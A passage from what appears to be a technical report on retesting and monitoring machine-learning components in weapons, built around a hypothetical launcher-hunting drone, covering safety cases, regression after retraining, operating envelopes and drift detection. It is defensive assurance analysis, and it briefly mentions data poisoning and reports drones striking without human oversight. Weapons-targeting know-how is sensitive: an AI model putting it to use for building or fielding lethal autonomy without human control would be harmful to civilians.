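Engineers can still use contracts around a learned model if the safety argument does not depend on the model alone. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated car that must brake before it gets too close to the vehicle in front. The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a learned camera model, and uses the median of the three readings. In the example, the manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the vehicle in front is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow.

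When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are within the permitted error, so the median must be too, regardless of the camera's reading. The researchers can therefore prove the distance contract for those conditions and use simulated tests only for the others. This gave them a stronger guarantee than testing the whole car as one unit with the same computing budget.

This design would also limit retesting. Engineers could retrain the camera model every week without affecting the proof for wide vehicles in clear air, and would repeat the simulated tests only for narrow vehicles and bad weather. The drone could use the same approach for distance or position, but it would be harder to use for recognition because a supplier is unlikely to guarantee that its sensor can tell a launcher from a lorry. The car's overall guarantee is also a probability that depends on how well the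 simulation represents real traffic, and an enemy can create situations that a simulation leaves out.

Even a precise contract can fail if the meaning of a message changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that contracts are not sufficient if interfaces do not preserve the semantics the contracts depend on. For example, when the drone's old detection model reported a confidence of 0.9, it might have been right 90 percent of the time, while a new model is right only 70 percent of the time. The score has the same format and range, and the engagement logic compares it with the same threshold, but the logic now permits attacks on weaker evidence. The paper discusses one possible remedy, which is to write specifications that relate a network's outputs to the symbols other components use. A contract for the drone could then specify how often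 a given confidence score should be right, and testers would have to check this after each retraining.

### Modular safety cases

Tracing identifies which test results a change has put in doubt, but officials also need to know which safety claims relied on those results. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. A traditional safety case covers one system in one fixed configuration. Bate and Kelly point out that this cancels much of the benefit of having replaceable parts.

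A modular safety case divides the argument into sections that engineers can revise separately. In one section, they might claim that the drone's interlocks block attacks outside the permitted area. They would cite the interlock test on version 3.2 as evidence and record that the claim depends on a position accurate to within 20 metres. If they later replaced the satellite navigation receiver, they could search for every claim that depended on position and check whether the new receiver was accurate enough.

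The sections need to be connected so that engineers can revise one without always having to revise the others. If the interlock section cited a specific paragraph about the old receiver, engineers would have to edit both sections whenever they revised that paragraph. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed recording the agreement between two sections in a separate contract. Engineers can then update the contract to point to the new evidence without editing the interlock section.

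Britain's defence industry tried this on the mission computer of a military aircraft. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* (Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, 2007) reports that, in the companies involved, the cost of recertifying after any non-trivial change depended on the size of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The team wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

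They began by predicting which changes were likely during the aircraft's life, such as new requirements, different uses and obsolete hardware. They then divided the safety case into sections so that each likely change would affect as few of them as possible. For each software element, they listed its guarantees and what those guarantees depended on. The drone's owners could do the same, for example by keeping the evidence for each type of terrain in its own section.

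The trial showed that a modular safety case was feasible for that computer, but not how much money it would save. The team covered only software and wrote the modular case alongside the conventional one, which the aircraft programme continued to use. Their process for recertifying individual changes was still immature. Fenn and colleagues warned that a small system might not benefit enough to justify the extra work, which could rule out the approach for a cheap drone with few expected updates.

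Eight years later, the Department of Defense still listed the lack of reusable evidence as a gap in its testing of autonomous systems. It described existing safety arguments as mostly manual, subjective and often not reusable.

A well-organised safety case can also be wrong. *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, draws some of its warnings from the safety case for the Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft. One Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades. The drone's owners could make a similar mistake by citing two years of service in the desert as evidence that it was safe to use in a forest.

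## Why a retrained model needs wider retesting than edited code

When engineers retrain the drone's detection model, whether on 50 new pictures or 50,000, dependency tracing marks all twelve original tests for repetition. Testers can often limit retesting of edited code to the subject of the edit, but new tests in snow are not enough for a model retrained on pictures of snow, because the retraining can also change what the model does in the desert. Some kinds of retraining require more tests than the original twelve.

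### How a new picture changes an old answer

An edit to conventional code affects behavior only in situations that use the edited part. When engineers changed the engagement logic to prefer the nearer of two launchers, the change did not affect missions in which the drone finds only one.

A trained model has no equivalent of an unused line. For each batch of training pictures, a program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the model's errors, and then adjusts every weight that is free to move. A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, illustrates the consequence. It labels a vehicle a launcher if this score is above zero:

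```
score = a × length of vehicle + b × brightness of ground
```

At first, *a* is 1 and *b* is −1. A launcher in snow has a length of 2 and a ground brightness of 3, so it scores −1 and the model misses it. A simple training rule adds a tenth of each input to its weight, which makes *a* 1.2 and *b* −0.7. The launcher now scores 0.3 and the model finds it. But the score of a lorry on pale sand, with a length of 1.5 and a brightness of 2, rises from −0.5 to 0.4, so the model now classifies it as a launcher, although the new picture contained neither a lorry nor sand.

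Real training also uses pictures of lorries, which push the weights back, but they correct only for what the training set contains. With hundreds of millions of weights, nobody can calculate which other answers will change, so engineers have to run both models on the same images and compare the answers.

### Equal scores with different failures

Suppose the drone's old and new models each label 95 percent of 2,000 test images correctly:

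| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model right | 1,840 | 60 | 1,900 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

The new model fixes 60 errors and makes 60 new ones, called negative flips, so its score is the same. If the fixed errors were failures to detect launchers under netting, and the new ones are cases of mistaking lorries for launchers, the drone will find more targets but also follow more civilians.

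The negative flip rate here is 60 out of 2,000, or 3 percent. If the two models made their errors independently, the new one would get wrong 5 percent of the 1,900 images the old one got right, or 95. The actual number, 60, is about 63 percent of that, so the models share some weaknesses but far from all of them.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured these flips in image classifiers, which give each picture a single label. Two networks with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, were both 78.3 percent accurate. They differed on 10.4 percent of the test images. The researchers then tried several kinds of update:

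| Change | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same design and data, trained again | 30.2% | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Twice as many pictures per category | 28.6% | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| The same, but starting from the old weights | 28.6% | 24.9% | 3.3% |
| 500 new categories added to the original 500 | 19.3% | 23.7% | 8.1% |
| A larger network | 30.2% | 25.9% | 4.9% |

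Doubling the number of training images clearly improved the model. It corrected errors on about 8.9 percent of the test images but misclassified 4.0 percent that the old model had gotten right, which are called negative flips. These networks are weak by current standards, and a more accurate model has room for fewer negative flips because each one is an error.

Newer models of other kinds show the same pattern. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared successive versions of small language models released between 2023 and 2025. All six updates raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points. Yet on one programming test, where the old models had got 43 to 125 answers right, an update broke 10 to 17 of them.

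Sheng and Lu also looked for an easy way to predict which correct answers would become wrong after an update, such as low confidence in the new model or a large shift in its output. No signal worked across all tasks and updates. On a multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence identified the newly wrong answers fairly well if the researchers first removed every question the old model had got wrong. Without that step, which requires knowing the right answers, it did little better than guessing. Testers therefore have no reliable way to choose a few stored images to rerun after retraining. They should rerun them all, which costs little, and look for savings in the range trials.

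### Models that agree on one test and differ on another

Comparing the models image by image is still not enough if the images are too easy. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's rank on the ordinary test gave little indication of its rank on the pixelated images.

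The researchers call this underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and do equally well on the ordinary test, and which one the engineers get depends on chance. Thirty versions of a much stronger classifier had the same problem. Their scores on the ordinary test were almost identical, at about 86 percent, but their scores on images with altered contrast had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

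They found something similar in a medical model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten copies of the model varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had nearly the same relation between predicted and actual disease rates on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different relations on the unfamiliar one. The drone's engagement logic uses a confidence score to permit attacks, so a difference like this could change which vehicles it attacks after someone fits a new camera.

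Even if version 12 of the detection model scores within a tenth of a point of version 11 on clear images, testers can't assume that version 11's results in dust apply to version 12. They have to repeat each stress test on each new set of weights. They also need stress tests for conditions that the training data omits, because models with similar scores can differ most under those conditions.

### What the operators have learned about the old model

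Supervisors who work with a model for months learn when to distrust it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to that knowledge after an update. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or compute the correct answer and earn nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, and its errors followed a rule that workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares.

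After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a more accurate version that was right 85 percent of the time. Teams did better if the new version made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they did worse than teams whose Marvin was never updated. The new version was better for anyone who knew nothing about it, since accepting every answer would have earned an average of 1 cent per object instead of nothing. But the new kinds of error hurt workers who had learned the old ones and now trusted Marvin where it was wrong.

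The game may exaggerate the effect, because real models rarely fail according to such a simple rule, and supervisors may know the old model too vaguely for retraining to make their knowledge much less useful. But the game may also understate the effect, because the workers learned the result of every decision and could adjust, while a drone's supervisors may get no such feedback.

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility, the share of the old model's right answers that the new one keeps. In the example with 2,000 images, it is 1,840 out of 1,900, or 97 percent. When they retrained models that predict crime, credit risk and hospital deaths, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, every model improved but compatibility was only 40 to 76 percent. These figures are probably unusually low because the first training sets were so small. Researchers have since applied the idea to explanations,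 according to *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026). If the drone's display highlighted the part of an image that led to each label, a new model could confuse supervisors by highlighting a different part, even if the label stayed the same.

Retraining therefore casts doubt on the results of tests with people at the display, especially the test of whether they notice a wrong label. Testers should repeat that test with supervisors who have used the old version. New recruits have no habits from the old version, so testing only them would miss this problem.

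### Added and relabelled data

In the experiments by Yan and colleagues, adding categories caused more negative flips than any other change. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, attribute this partly to each new category reducing the margin by which the model separates the existing ones, so that a small shift can make a correct answer wrong. When they added categories to an image classifier, its error rate on the old categories rose from 25.6 to 28.4 percent, and 9.2 percent of the images were negative flips.

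If engineers add fuel trucks to the drone's labels, testers should therefore expect new mistakes about launchers and lorries too. Adding pictures of existing categories is less disruptive on average, but it still puts every recognition result in doubt. The new pictures could also be faulty. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, warns that corrupted or deliberately poisoned data could greatly reduce a model's performance. An enemy who guessed that operators reuse the drone's footage for training could stage misleading scenes for the drone to film.

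None of these experiments isolates relabelling, in which engineers keep the images but change their labels. Unlike adding data, relabelling usually changes the test set too. Suppose officials decide that burnt-out launchers should no longer count as launchers, and 50 of the 2,000 test images contain one. The old model labelled 45 of them as launchers and the other five as no target. Under the new labels, its correct answers fall from 1,900 to 1,860, or from 95 to 93 percent, without any retraining. A new model that scores 94 percent on the new labels is therefore better than the old one, even though the old model's recorded score is higher. Testers have to regrade the old model before comparing the two, and they also need to regrade any range result that depended on the old definition.

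### A new random seed

When engineers retrain a model on the same data with a new seed, how closely the new model matches the original seems to depend heavily on the task and the amount of data.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, to detect new objects from a few examples. Across three random seeds, the standard deviation of the detection score averaged 28 percent of the mean, and one of the least stable results came from the largest test set. By contrast, *3D Primitives are a Spatial Language for VLMs* (2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model to answer questions about space and reports standard deviations of 1.5 percentage points or less across seeds. Those are deviations in average scores, and two models with the same average can still fail on different questions.

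Changing only the random seed used in training puts the same test results in doubt as a full retraining. The programme can at least measure how much scores vary by training several copies with different seeds and testing them all. If scores vary by two points between copies, a one-point gain after training on new data may be due to chance.

### Fine-tuning

Engineers would most likely build the drone's detector by fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a broad set of pictures and training it further on a small set of their own. Fine-tuning can make the model worse in ways that the twelve original tests could not reveal.

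Object detectors draw a box around each object and name it. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four types of detector on narrow sets of objects and checked whether they still drew boxes around objects outside those sets. Accuracy on the chosen objects rose, but the share of other objects that the detectors boxed fell for all four types, by between 5 and 63 percentage points under a strict standard for how closely a box must fit. Under a looser standard, one detector, OWLv2, boxed 98 percent of 21,861 such objects before fine-tuning and 78 percent afterwards. Its ability to name them fell much further.

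Scores on the chosen objects can't measure how the model performs on other objects, because the test images contain none of the others. Two fine-tuning methods with identical accuracy differed by 11 points in coverage. Among five copies trained with different seeds, the most accurate had the worst coverage.

If engineers fine-tune the drone's detector to label launchers and lorries more reliably, it could pass every recognition test and still become less likely to notice an ambulance, or people standing beside a launcher. Anything it missed would not reach the tracker or the operator display. Testers therefore need to run the model before and after fine-tuning on an additional set of images containing objects the drone has no label for. Bui and colleagues report that this requires one extra evaluation pass. They also found that three types of detector tended to lose the same categories, so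 a programme could learn which objects to check first.

### Compression for a smaller chip

Engineers often shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, a process called quantisation. Although this involves no training, it can reduce accuracy much more in some conditions than in others. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) stored the weights of several image classifiers as 4-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. One classifier's accuracy fell from 79.9 to 78.9 percent on ordinary images, but from 39.5 to 33.8 percent on images with severely altered contrast. Another classifier lost almost no accuracy on images with severe noise.

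Testers also can't assume that a change will affect every model's robustness in the same direction. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026) tested 26 crowd-counting models on 23 kinds of image damage. Converting the models to 8-bit numbers made some more robust to damage and others less so, and it changed which models ranked best. It did not consistently make them faster.

Compressing the drone's model mainly puts in doubt its test results in dust and at dusk, along with any result that depends on speed, such as tracking a fast vehicle. Testers should run the compressed model on the drone's own chip, because a score from the full-size model on a laboratory computer is evidence about a different version.

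### A supplier's new version

If the drone's maker builds on a model from another company, the supplier may change the data, the design and the random seed at once without disclosing any of it. The maker should treat the result as a new model, but it will want to know whether a quick check could replace most of the retesting.

In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried such a check on programs that tell a vision-language model where to zoom before it clicks on a computer screen. A program that helps one model can hinder another. The researchers tested two model changes, from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5 and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. The full test let the new model choose its own close-ups. The reduced check replayed the close-ups the old model had chosen and asked the new model to read them.

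Decisions based on replay alone turned out at least as well as those that added a limited number of full tests. But no program detectably switched from helpful to harmful or the reverse, so the experiment couldn't show whether replay would catch a switch. It also covered only moves to a larger model from the same company. Replay fell short mainly in the 4 to 18 percent of tasks where the old close-ups had all missed the target.

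Stored footage from the drone has the same weakness if the old model influenced where the camera pointed. A supplier's update therefore casts doubt on the drone's performance across the whole mission, as well as on its recognition test results.

### Learning in the field

The National Academies noted in 2023 that most AI models did not learn by themselves in the field, and that retraining one under operational conditions would require regression testing. A drone that updates its model every night combines several of the changes above, because it adds data, often without checked labels, and fine-tunes on whatever it recorded that day.

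Laboratory studies of detectors that learn in stages give some idea of the risk. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026) reports that such detectors tend to forget the categories they learned first. Detectors trained with its method forget less, but they still have trouble with small or hidden objects and with ones that blend into the background, as a camouflaged launcher would.

These studies often measure accuracy at the end of a series of training steps, but a drone that learns in the field could attack after any step. *Class-wise LoRA Anchoring for Continual Post-Training of Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (2026), for example, trains a detector on a series of tasks, including aerial images of ships and thermal images of people, and reports its accuracy at the end. A drone's operators would need to test each new version before it flew, or let the drone collect data in the field and install new weights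 only after testing at base. The second option turns field learning into ordinary retraining, and is probably the only one that a test organisation could manage at present.

### How far engineers can limit the change

Engineers can train a new model to keep more of the old one's right answers. Yan and colleagues proposed penalising the new model during training for departing from the old one's output, with a heavier penalty on pictures the old model got right. When they retrained the same network on the same data, this cut negative flips (pictures the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) from 6.4 to 2.4 percent, but raised the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. Averaging 16 networks cut flips to 1.7 percent, but needs about 16 times the computing.

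The method did much less when they added categories, cutting flips only from 8.1 to 7.1 percent. Ricci and colleagues improved on this by protecting the margins around old categories. One version of their method cut flips from 9.2 to 6.1 percent with no loss of overall accuracy. At Fujitsu, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, instead protected one chosen class, as a weapons programme might do with ambulances, while updating a model trained on car images for security use.

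These methods improve an update but justify little reduction in testing. If the drone's 60 new errors fell by the same proportion as in the best case above, about 16 would remain, and testers would still have to identify them. Protection on ordinary images also may not extend to difficult ones. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that Yan and colleagues did not design their method to prevent a loss of robustness, so a new model could keep the old one's right answers and still become easier for an enemy to fool.

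Another approach is to freeze most of the weights and train the rest, but the share that stays frozen doesn't reliably indicate how much the behaviour changes. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues repaired their compressed models by adding a small trained part, which increased the number of weights by less than 1 percent. On one model, it raised accuracy on noisy images from 19.7 to 27.0 percent. An equally small part could presumably do as much harm. For detectors, Bui and colleagues found that the best number of layers to freeze depended on the design. They recovered some lost coverage by mixing a quarter of the original model back in, which lowered accuracy on the chosen objects by at most 2.5 points. The mixture is a new model, however, and needs its own tests.

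Freezing a model's weights justifies narrower retesting when it leaves the old calculation unchanged. *Textual Inversion for Efficient Adaptation of Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors Without Forgetting* (2025) describes a detector that searches for whatever objects a written prompt names. Engineers teach it a new object by training a new word for the prompt while all the model's weights stay frozen. If a prompt leaves out the new word, the detector does the same calculation as before, so testers could keep the old results for that prompt. But old and new words in the same prompt can influence one another, so the old results may not hold when a prompt contains both.

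A veto also limits what can change. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a system that keeps one model for answering questions about images and adds only the option of declining to answer. Its developers set the threshold for declining by measuring, on separate images, how many right answers they would lose. If engineers added such a veto to the drone's existing model, the drone could miss launchers it used to attack, but it would not approve a vehicle it would have rejected before in the same image. Testers could focus on the missed launchers and any delay the veto causes.

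The case for keeping old results is strongest for rule-based interlocks, because engineers can test them without the model. Suppose that before retraining, testers sent the drone's interlocks simulated attack requests from every part of the boundary, at permitted and forbidden times, with and without an abort order. Those results do not depend on which vehicles the model recognises, so they remain valid after retraining as long as the interlocks receive the same kinds of message and share no processor or memory with the model. Testers would still repeat the complete mission to check the connection between the model and the interlocks. They would also need to repeat every recognition test, because the interlocks would not stop an attack if the model mistook a lorry inside the permitted area for a launcher.

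## Recognising when the operating conditions have changed

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air-defence battery protecting Dhahran's air base did not fire at it. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US audit office GAO, the battery had been running for over 100 hours without a restart, and its radar searched for the Scud in the wrong place.

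When a Patriot's radar detects a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and processes radar signals only from that area, the range gate. The prediction depends on the time, which the computer stored as a whole number of tenths of a second. To use it, the computer had to convert it to a number with a fractional part, and its 24-bit registers made the result slightly inaccurate. The error grew the longer the computer ran:

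| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, a Patriot's range gate had shifted by half its size, and the system could no longer track a Scud. After 100 hours, the shift was five times as large.

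The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to Mach 2, and to run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place and faced Scuds flying at about Mach 5. Two weeks before the attack on Dhahran, the Army learned from Israeli data that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long. They wrote a correction but did not calculate when the system would fail. On February 21 they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) describes Army documents showing that the correction reached Saudi Arabia on February 24. It reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

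A written trigger could have prevented the failure by requiring the crew to restart a battery once it had run longer than its longest test, and by keeping that limit in place until testers had completed a longer run. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so with an eight-hour limit the crew would have lost at most four and a half minutes a day. The gate would have shifted by no more than 55 metres. A trigger based on the new, faster target might not have been enough, because a Patriot could have passed a test against Scuds if the test took place in its first few hours of running.

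The Army also depended on Israel for the evidence. American commanders had portable data recorders but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. GAO reports that Israeli commanders used recorders and shared the results.

### Writing the operating envelope as limits

A crew cannot act on a phrase like "very long run times". Each limit in an operating envelope needs a number that comes from the tests and a way to measure it in the field. For the launcher-hunting drone, part of the envelope might look like this, with invented numbers:

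| Condition | Tested range | How the unit checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time since restart | Up to 6 hours | Onboard clock |
| Camera angle | 30 to 60 degrees below the horizon | Flight computer |
| Visibility | At least 3 kilometres | Weather report |
| Snow on the ground | None | Scout flight |
| Tree cover | Up to 10 percent of the search area | Recent satellite images |
| Civilian traffic | Up to 20 vehicles an hour on any road | Scout flight |
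| Age of the map of forbidden areas | Up to 7 days | Date stamp |
| Supervisors | One for every two drones, with the full training course | Duty roster |
| Network | Only the radios, data feeds and software versions in the tests | Automatic inventory |

People can detect the changes in the last three rows without statistics. If a unit gives one supervisor four drones, or an ally connects a new source of target reports, someone can see before takeoff that the drone is outside its envelope.

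The age of the map matters because civilians move. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. The school's site had been part of a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it, but a drone that relies on a stored map of forbidden areas could also hit a school if the map were out of date, even if its software worked correctly.

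Camera angle can matter just as much. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program for detecting missiles on the ground, which did well when images showed a single missile from a slanted angle. When the Air Force switched to another sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right only about 25 percent of the time.

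Limits on single conditions can still leave gaps. Testers might have flown the drone at dusk and in dust separately, but never in both together. They cannot test every combination, because eight conditions with three levels each already produce 6,561, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions. The envelope should therefore list the tested combinations and exclude the riskiest untested ones.

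Some gaps may also not show up in any list of conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitoring to aircraft landings, points out that the limits set for a whole system do not always match the limits of the data behind its model. Engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions in advance. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a model only approximates its intended operating domain, so parts of that domain are poorly covered. The drone could therefore be within every limit in the table and still meet a type of scene that it handles badly.

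### When a place counts as new

Whether the drone needs testing in a new place depends more on how the place looks to its camera than on distance or borders. A desert 2,000 kilometres away may look the same as the desert where it passed its tests, while snow may turn a familiar valley into a new environment overnight. The Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* cites figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that suggest how much snow can matter. Soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, did so about 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. Newer models may do better, but their owners would still have to measure by how much.

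A workable rule could first treat a place as new if any condition or listed combination of conditions falls outside the tested envelope. If everything is within range, a scout drone collects a few hundred images, and engineers train a simple program to distinguish them from images from the original tests. If the program does no better than chance, there is no sign that the place is new. If it does clearly better, people label a sample of the drone's images and run the detection model on them, and the place counts as new if the model makes more errors than its approval allows.

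The labelling step prevents a lot of needless testing, because the program might separate the two sets of images by sky colour, which may not affect how well the drone recognises a launcher.

### Detecting drift

The same comparison can continue while the drone is in service, to detect drift in its incoming data. The simplest detectors compare that data with a reference set, such as the data from the original tests.

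How well drift detectors work depends heavily on the method and the amount of data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors on a table of personal data, first for 30 days without drift. The population stability index, which is popular in industry, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, but on fewer than two days when it had 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of values in two samples, raised almost no false alarms at any batch size. It also detected up to 90 percent of the days with drift when the drift was large. A program that guesses which set a record came from, like the one in the rule for new places, detected at most 46 percent. The rule for new places should therefore not rely on that program alone, although a version designed for images might do better.

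Singh's false-alarm counts for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test look suspiciously low. With its false-alarm rate set at 5 percent, the test should have raised about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but it averaged 0.4 or fewer. Singh also concludes that stricter thresholds reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts are the same with and without them.

A detector of this kind can also flag a real change in the data that doesn't harm the model's performance. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that such tests don't consider the model's performance, so they can lead to unnecessary retraining.

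Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, tried to detect only harmful drift. Their monitor generates many slightly different versions of a model's last layer and measures how often their answers differ from the model's own. It first does this on familiar data. If the disagreement on new data is larger than almost anything it recorded there, it raises an alarm. The researchers allowed a false-alarm rate of 10 percent and tested the monitor on three sets of data that they knew would make a model perform worse:

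| New data | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| Photographs from a slightly different collection process | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Heart patients at different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |

The heart results varied widely between runs. On the photographs, where the change was subtle, five of the seven rival methods detected it at most 12 percent of the time even with 50 samples, barely above the false-alarm rate. The best rival detected it 83 percent of the time, but it needs the original training data and extra training in the field. The new monitor raised few alarms, as intended, on hospital records that changed over time without making the model much worse.

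Operators can also monitor the model's confidence. DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty*, a guide to a software toolkit for testers, demonstrates this with an object detector trained on everyday photographs. The toolkit measures how evenly the detector spreads its confidence across possible labels, and compares any shift with the normal variation between familiar images. The resulting ratio was 0.20 for more everyday photographs and 3.43 for pictures taken by drones over the sea, which raised an alarm. But this was a single example of an extreme change, so it gives little evidence of how often the method would detect a new pattern of camouflage.

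Confidence can also stay high when a model fails. In the Air Force test, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence, so a monitor triggered by low confidence would probably have missed the problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead proposes checking whether an image activates the internal features that the model relies on, and discarding the answer if it does not. This could catch cases where an image looks normal but the model gives a confident answer for the wrong reasons.

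The most direct method is to have people label a sample of recent images and count the model's errors. It is slower than the others, and small samples often miss a rise in the error rate. Suppose the drone's model normally gets 5 percent of images wrong, and the unit audits 100 images a week and raises an alarm at ten or more errors. About 3 percent of normal weeks would produce a false alarm. If the error rate doubled to 10 percent, the audit would detect the change in only 55 percent of weeks. If it tripled, the audit would detect it in about 94 percent.

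Labels may also arrive late or not at all. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), banks can wait months to learn whether a borrower will default, so companies monitor changes in the input data instead, even though these changes correlate only weakly with losses in performance. For the drone, automatic checks could select the images most worth labelling. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models* describes a similar combination of automatic detection and human judgement for the US Army Research Laboratory.

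### How false alarms add up

A daily check with a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces 365 × 0.01, or about 3.7, false alarms a year. If conditions change for the worse twice a year and the check detects three quarters of those changes, it also produces 1.5 correct alarms a year. About seven in ten alarms will then be false, and the crew may learn to ignore them all.

Running more checks increases the number of days with false alarms. With 20 independent checks, each with a 1 percent daily false-alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm on 18 percent of days, or about 66 days a year. Engineers can bring the combined rate back to about 1 percent a day by cutting each check's rate to 0.05 percent, but each check will then miss more real changes.

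They could instead wait for alarms on two consecutive days. If the days were independent, a single check would raise a false alarm only about once in 27 years. But a check that detects a real change on half of all days would take six days on average to confirm it, instead of two. Days are also rarely independent. For example, a week of harmless haze could set off the check every morning.

An alarm should therefore lead first to a quick review, such as looking at the images and labelling a sample. If every alarm led to the ten-week test campaign from the first section, the false alarms from one daily check would take up about 37 weeks a year.

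### Monitoring a weapon in war

The few decisions that armed forces can confirm as right or wrong are a biased sample. A unit may have film of the vehicles its drone attacked, but it seldom inspects the ones the drone did not attack. If the enemy finds better camouflage, the drone will attack less often, and its record of confirmed hits may look as good as before. The unit could get some reliable data on missed targets by parking captured or replica launchers in territory it controls and checking how many the drone finds.

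Some weapons also have no link through which anyone could monitor them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts who examined Russia's V2U drone found no communication parts for operator control. It concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy has described a test in which Ukrainian drones selected and struck targets without human oversight, but Kyiv has not confirmed it.

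A weapon without a communications link has to carry its monitor on board. The National Academies supported monitoring AI while it operates. The Department of Defense describes one form, runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks for abnormal behaviour and can switch the system to a safe mode. The Department warns that this uses computing power and that safe limits are hard to define. Nguyen and colleagues' monitor might suit a small drone because it doesn't need to store the training data. But it needs a batch of images before it can raise an alarm, and a drone on a one-way mission may attack before it has collected enough. The unit could first send a reusable scout with the same camera and model over the area to collect the images.

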